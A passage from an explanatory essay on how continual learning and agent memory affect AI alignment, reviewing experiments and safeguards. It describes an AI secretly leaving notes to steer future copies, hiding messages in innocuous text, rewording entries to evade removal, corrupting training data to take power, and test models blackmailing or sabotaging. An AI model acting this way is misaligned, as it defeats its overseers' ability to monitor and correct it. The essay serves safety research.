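In the experiments so far, researchers supplied most of the troublesome memories or set up the events behind them. A few newer studies give the model more control over what it writes about itself, and their results are less alarming.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, tested drafts in conversations and decided when to stop. Some runs had no assigned goal, while others asked the model to make itself happier or better. The two Claude models stopped in every run, but GPT-4o stopped in only 11% of its runs. Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's unfinished runs to 101 rounds. All six models wrote down much the same core values, including honesty, clarity and curiosity, and these remained even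 in the longest run, although the wording kept changing.

This result counts against the idea that values will drift whenever a model can edit them. The test was mild, however, because the models had no job to learn from, only conversations they had set up themselves. Stroganov also measured what the prompts contained, not how the models behaved. Most of the models were from late 2025, though GPT-4o was older.

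*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes an experiment in which each coding agent had an assigned set of values, such as openness or conservation. In one version, the agents could revise their values after each round. The revisions made the agents more alike, and the gap between the best and worst average scores was a third as wide as with fixed values. Revision lowered the scores of agents that started with openness and raised the scores of those that started with conservation. The researchers measured success at the task and didn't test whether the revised values affected the agents' other behavior.

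A longer-running experiment comes closer to what Herd asked for. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) put 25 agents in a simulated world where they needed water to survive. All ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, but their starting characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. Each agent wrote its own memories and scored them for importance. Once the scores added up to a set total, the agent reread some of the memories alongside its original and current descriptions of itself, and could then revise its stated values and moral boundaries.

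Few agents changed their boundaries. In one set of three runs, nine of the 25 agents did so when water was easiest to get, and four of 25 did in each of the two harsher settings. Across all nine runs, the agents added 111 boundaries. The largest group, 27, were promises not to deceive themselves, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." In the easiest setting of the set described above, the ruthless agents added the most boundaries. Perhaps Claude's training was pulling these characters back towards decency, in which case they drifted towards what the developers intended. The experiment can't establish this, because every agent had an assigned character. Showing an agent its old and new descriptions side by side may also have led it to think it was supposed to change.

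Ng and colleagues don't claim that the agents acquired lasting values or changed how they acted. The sample is also skewed, because it includes only agents that lived long enough to reflect. Only three of the 75 agents in that set of runs survived to the end.

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, an essay on how working conditions might change agents' preferences, opens with a note that Gemini 3 Pro wrote to its future self. In it, the model warns of arbitrary rules and says to "remember the feeling of having no voice", but also advises its future self to "simply execute the task as given". A model can evidently put a grievance into its notes while still recommending obedience.

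An agent's stored memories may keep affecting its behaviour after its self-description is corrected. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a small test in which GPT-4.1 mini started with a self-description that emphasised caution. The experimenter replaced it with one that emphasised quick, confident answers, and let the model build up memories of users rewarding such answers. Restoring the cautious description didn't restore the cautious behaviour while the memories remained. The test concerned a style of answering, so it provides little evidence about deeper values.

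### Beliefs, conduct or values?

The studies measure different things, and only some of them let the agent decide what to remember.

| Study | What the agent carried forward | Who chose it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Conversations and texts, within one session | Mostly the researchers | Stated beliefs and tool choices |
| AI personhood test on Qwen3-32B | A belief, in the weights | The researcher | Beliefs, and conduct in some settings |
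| Shao and colleagues, coding test | Strategies from past work | The agent, as part of a fixed procedure | Conduct |
| Shao and colleagues, 40 cases | Records of rewarded actions | The researchers | Conduct |
| Dabas and colleagues | A user's preferences | The researchers | Conduct |
| Vaid, notes test | Notes on an earlier problem | The agent | Conduct, very slightly |
| Stroganov | Its own system prompt | The agent | Wording, but not the core stated values |
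| Ng and colleagues | Its own memories and self-description | The agent | Stated values, in a minority of agents |

The evidence is strongest for changes in behavior, which is what Herd's claim about functional alignment requires. The coding agent that stopped refusing nearly half of the harmful requests is a clear example. No study shows that an agent's underlying values changed. The coding agent may have been copying the style of its strategies, and the agents in the simulated world changed only what they wrote about themselves.

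Of these experiments, only MicroVerse let agents choose their own memories over a long run, and its runs lasted at most 300 steps in a toy world. None of the studies followed an agent through weeks of real work while it chose its own notes, and then compared its behavior with that of the version its developers had tested.

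## What does this mean for training, testing and safeguards?

When a model's weights are frozen, people use the same version that testers examined. Safety training also comes last, so later learning can't overwrite it. Samuel Knoche, in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, writes that many alignment techniques rely on the weights staying frozen. Developers shape a model's behavior during training, look for failures before release, and then ship a model that stays the same. The 2025 keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* is also about how many methods of testing and aligning AI don't suit a model that keeps changing.

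An agent whose only memory is a notes file still has frozen weights, but its behavior also depends on the notes, which the testers never saw.

### What developers lose

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats learning on the job as an extra phase of training with a different objective. Before release, developers choose what a model learns from, so they can remove tasks that reward bad behavior and add enough material to keep the model aligned. After release, the agent learns from whatever work people assign and becomes more like one that succeeds at it. Some of that work rewards bad behavior. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding the obvious signs of AI writing.

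Ordinary work may be enough to make agents less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents' safety declined even when they learned from harmless experience, much as it did for Shao and colleagues' coding agent. The experiments ran for at most 800 learning steps, so they can't show whether the decline would level off or continue over months of real use.

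Learning could also make a safety habit ineffective without removing it. A model learns to refuse harmful requests based on its idea of harm during training. Knoche warns that if this idea later changes, the model may no longer refuse the same requests.

Memory also makes testing harder. Automated tools can now put a model through thousands of scenarios before release, but an agent with months of memories may behave differently from the one tested. Testers could write an artificial memory store of the same size, but they can't easily reproduce the history behind a real one, in which each memory influenced what the agent did next, and so what it stored next. They could instead test the agent at intervals after release, which is expensive, or test it without realistic memories and hope the results carry over. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism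 about this last option, but only for agents that store memories as text and can't change much from the tested version.

Developers also lose some of the benefit of filtering pretraining data. Filtering keeps dangerous information out of the weights, and a model with frozen weights can take in only a limited amount of it from a context window. An agent that keeps learning could pick it up later. Companies can check a customer's whole fine-tuning dataset at once, but a malicious user could give an agent the same material one piece at a time.

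Plex, the commenter who thought most current alignment efforts "will fall apart", gave memory as one of the main reasons. Plex expected that the patterns an agent learns would tend towards seeking power, and called the combination the core mechanism of doom. Herd agreed that this tendency is real and very dangerous, but not that it is inevitable. He expected several existing methods to stay relevant to a learning agent, including human feedback, fine-tuning, behavioral tests and efforts to understand a model's internal workings.

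Herd's reply also drew on two fictional accounts of AI takeover, one of them the scenario *AI 2027*. He thought the developers in both hardly tried to give their AI good goals until it already had goals of its own. He suggested that a team that started earlier might find the task fairly easy or effectively impossible, and that abstract arguments couldn't settle which. By the time he commented on Knoche's post, Herd had become somewhat more optimistic about aligning models that keep learning, but he was still not very optimistic.

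The problems with training and testing support Herd's view that existing methods leave a gap. They show that developers would know less about an agent after months of use, but not that the agent would have become worse. Plex's prediction requires a reason to expect the agent to change in a dangerous direction.

### How a rare value could spread

Alex Mallen offered such a reason in 2025 in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. "Memetic spread" means that one running copy of a model passes a value or goal to others through shared memory or later training.

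Most passing goals give a copy no reason to influence other copies. A copy that badly wants to finish a spreadsheet, for example, has no need to change what another copy wants next month. But a copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to make later copies want the same thing, and shared memory gives it a way to do so. Such values could therefore become common even if they start out rare, and Mallen considers many of them dangerous.

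In his example, an AI sometimes notices that it dislikes how its developer handles AI welfare. Usually it does something minor, such as replacing the filler text that models process with something more pleasant. Occasionally it writes a note to make future copies care more about AI welfare. It keeps the note secret because it thinks the developer would object to the cost, which it can do because humans can't read its memory. Over time this value might grow strong enough for the AI to try to take power over the company, for instance by secretly corrupting the data used to train future models. Mallen adds that the AI's motives might be justifiable.

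Tests before release could easily miss this problem, since the AI would rarely or never have schemed by then. The problem might also appear only after a long chain of memory changes, in a deployment much larger than any test the developer could afford.

Some kinds of continued training would give a copy little opportunity to pass anything on. For example, if developers train the model on human ratings of how well it does its tasks, humans decide which behavior to reinforce. The risk is greater if developers train the model on its own recent conversations and projects so that it will remember them.

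Mallen called the threat speculative. There was no clear example of it at the time, and he didn't know whether such values would spread through a memory store, shared documents or further training. The nearest real case in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is "spiral personas", characters adopted by chatbots that persuaded users to post text online that would bring up the same character in other chats. Those chatbots needed people to spread the text. Das and colleagues' agents could pass on a goal without people's help, but the researchers had supplied the goal.

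Mallen's argument explains why a copy would write such a note better than it explains why other copies would adopt its message. A later copy could ignore the note or report it. The value would die out if each copy that held it persuaded, on average, fewer than one other copy to adopt it. How well the original training holds up in the copies that read the notes therefore matters as much as what a rare copy writes.

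### Safeguards and their costs

Herd's main proposal, set out in *System 2 alignment*, is to check memories before an agent stores them. The title comes from the psychological term for slow, deliberate reasoning. Before an agent acts, adopts a subgoal or updates its memory, a review step assesses the consequences, including whether a memory update would change the agent's beliefs in ways that might alter its effective alignment. Herd's example is an agent deciding that "person" means any sapient or sentient entity, which is nearly the same as the belief about AIs being people.

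Herd recommends having a separate model review the agent's plans, or at least a fresh copy that hasn't followed the agent's whole train of thought. An agent that reviews its own plan will tend to approve it, since it had reasons for making the plan. The reviews could take little computing if the system saves the most careful ones for important decisions. Developers would also have commercial reasons to build this in, because it could stop an agent from wasting money or embarrassing the company.

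A reviewer would probably be best at catching beliefs that look suspicious as written. It might miss a set of coding tips that each look harmless but together make the agent less likely to refuse. When the reviewer rejects something, Herd doubts that inserting an instruction to do something else and letting the agent continue would always work. He also worries that people would oversee the process sloppily and gain as much false security as real security. He says he doesn't know whether the approach will work for real AGI.

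One reason to keep memory as text is that reviewers can read it. Mallen warns that this may make an agent less competitive, and that an AI could still hide a message in text that looks innocent. Text is also easy to copy. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a scenario in which an agent reproduces itself by copying the files that define its personality and starting new agents with them, without stealing any weights. Reviewers also can't always see the thinking behind a note they can read. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

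Developers could limit the spread of a bad conclusion by giving groups of agents separate memory stores, or by running some agents with no memory. But agents that don't share memories can't learn from each other's work. Mallen expects future agents to need more shared information than current ones do, for example to work on large codebases that other copies built over a long time.

Resetting an agent is more drastic, but the developer can almost always go back to the version it released, which wasn't badly misaligned. Regular resets also limit how long a bad conclusion can last. But they delete useful lessons too, and those lessons were the reason for giving the agent memory. A company that depends on what its agents have learned will be reluctant to reset them often.

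Less drastically, people could look for bad entries and remove only those. The earlier made-up calculation, in which an agent reaches a troubling conclusion with probability *p* per session, assumed that nobody ever did. Now suppose that someone removes a stored conclusion with probability *r* per session. If the conclusion is present in a share *x* of sessions, it newly appears in *p*(1 − *x*) of them and disappears in *rx*. In the long run these balance, which gives

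*x* = *p*/(*p* + *r*)

With *p* = 0.001 and *r* = 0.01, the conclusion is present in about 9% of sessions. Without removal, it would eventually be present in nearly all of them. Review before storage lowers *p*. If a reviewer blocked nine out of ten such conclusions, the share would fall to about 1%. With review but no removal, the conclusion would still become almost certain to appear, but it would take ten times as long.

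But *r* may depend on what the agent thinks of the conclusion. Mallen suggests periodically asking the AI whether its memory shows signs of memetic spread, but notes that the AI may choose not to report anything it endorses. It might also reword the entry so that people overlook it. If *r* fell to 0.001, the conclusion would be present in half of all sessions, and if it fell to 0.0001, in 91%. So the people or models removing these entries shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of its memory.

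Developers could avoid that dependence by repeatedly rerunning their alignment tests during deployment, with the agent's real memories in place. This takes a lot of staff time and computing, and Mallen points out that the audit team may already be busy with the next model. Some checks would take less work, such as looking for memories that agents refer to unusually often or that noticeably change their behavior. While the AI is still trustworthy, developers could also ask it to help write artificial memory stores that contain bad ideas, then test how readily those ideas spread.

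### Can character training keep up?

Developers could rely less on all these safeguards if the agent's values were hard to change. Character training tries to achieve this by giving a model stable dispositions. For agents whose weights keep changing, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests repeating a small amount of this training every day before the agent returns to work. Developers would have to pay for it for as long as the agent kept learning. The training would also have to generalize to situations it didn't cover, because nobody can predict everything an agent will encounter.

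*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training on examples of good behavior worked much better when the examples included the AI's ethical reasoning. In fictional dilemmas where Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar cases in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

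The most efficient training used conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations looked much less like the test, but three million tokens of them (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process) worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like cases. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

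In a separate experiment on a smaller Claude model, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is encouraging for models that keep learning. However, the later training was meant to make the model harmless, while a job may reward something else. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that encourages cheating, which is close to the case that worries Herd. They also didn't test agents with lasting memory.

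Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, was less positive in December 2026, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on cases resembling a test improved behavior mainly on that test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Still, the more positive results came from fictional dilemmas and older models, whereas Lindsey was writing after Claude models had attacked real computer systems. Character training probably makes an agent's starting values sturdier, but developers can't yet rely on it to replace checks on what the agent learns.

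### How memory could help

Memory could also make some safety work easier. If an agent stores what it learns as text, people can read what it knows and believes as well as what it is currently thinking. A commenter on *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggested that an agent's choice of what to remember may reveal its values better than its answers do, because that choice is harder to fake.

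If an agent learns quickly, developers might also be able to correct it quickly. Today, when a released model misbehaves in an unexpected situation, developers often just add a line to its system prompt. With continual learning, they could retrain it on that situation soon after they notice the problem, and the fix might be more reliable. It is unclear whether a method that teaches new skills well would teach better behavior equally well.

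Finally, an agent that remembers its actions can give a fuller account of them. Researchers have tried training models to confess to misbehavior, but by the time a model is asked to confess, software may have removed its earlier reasoning or cut off part of the conversation. The model then has to explain a decision without access to the reasoning or context behind it. A detailed memory would preserve that information, though the agent would still have to report it honestly.
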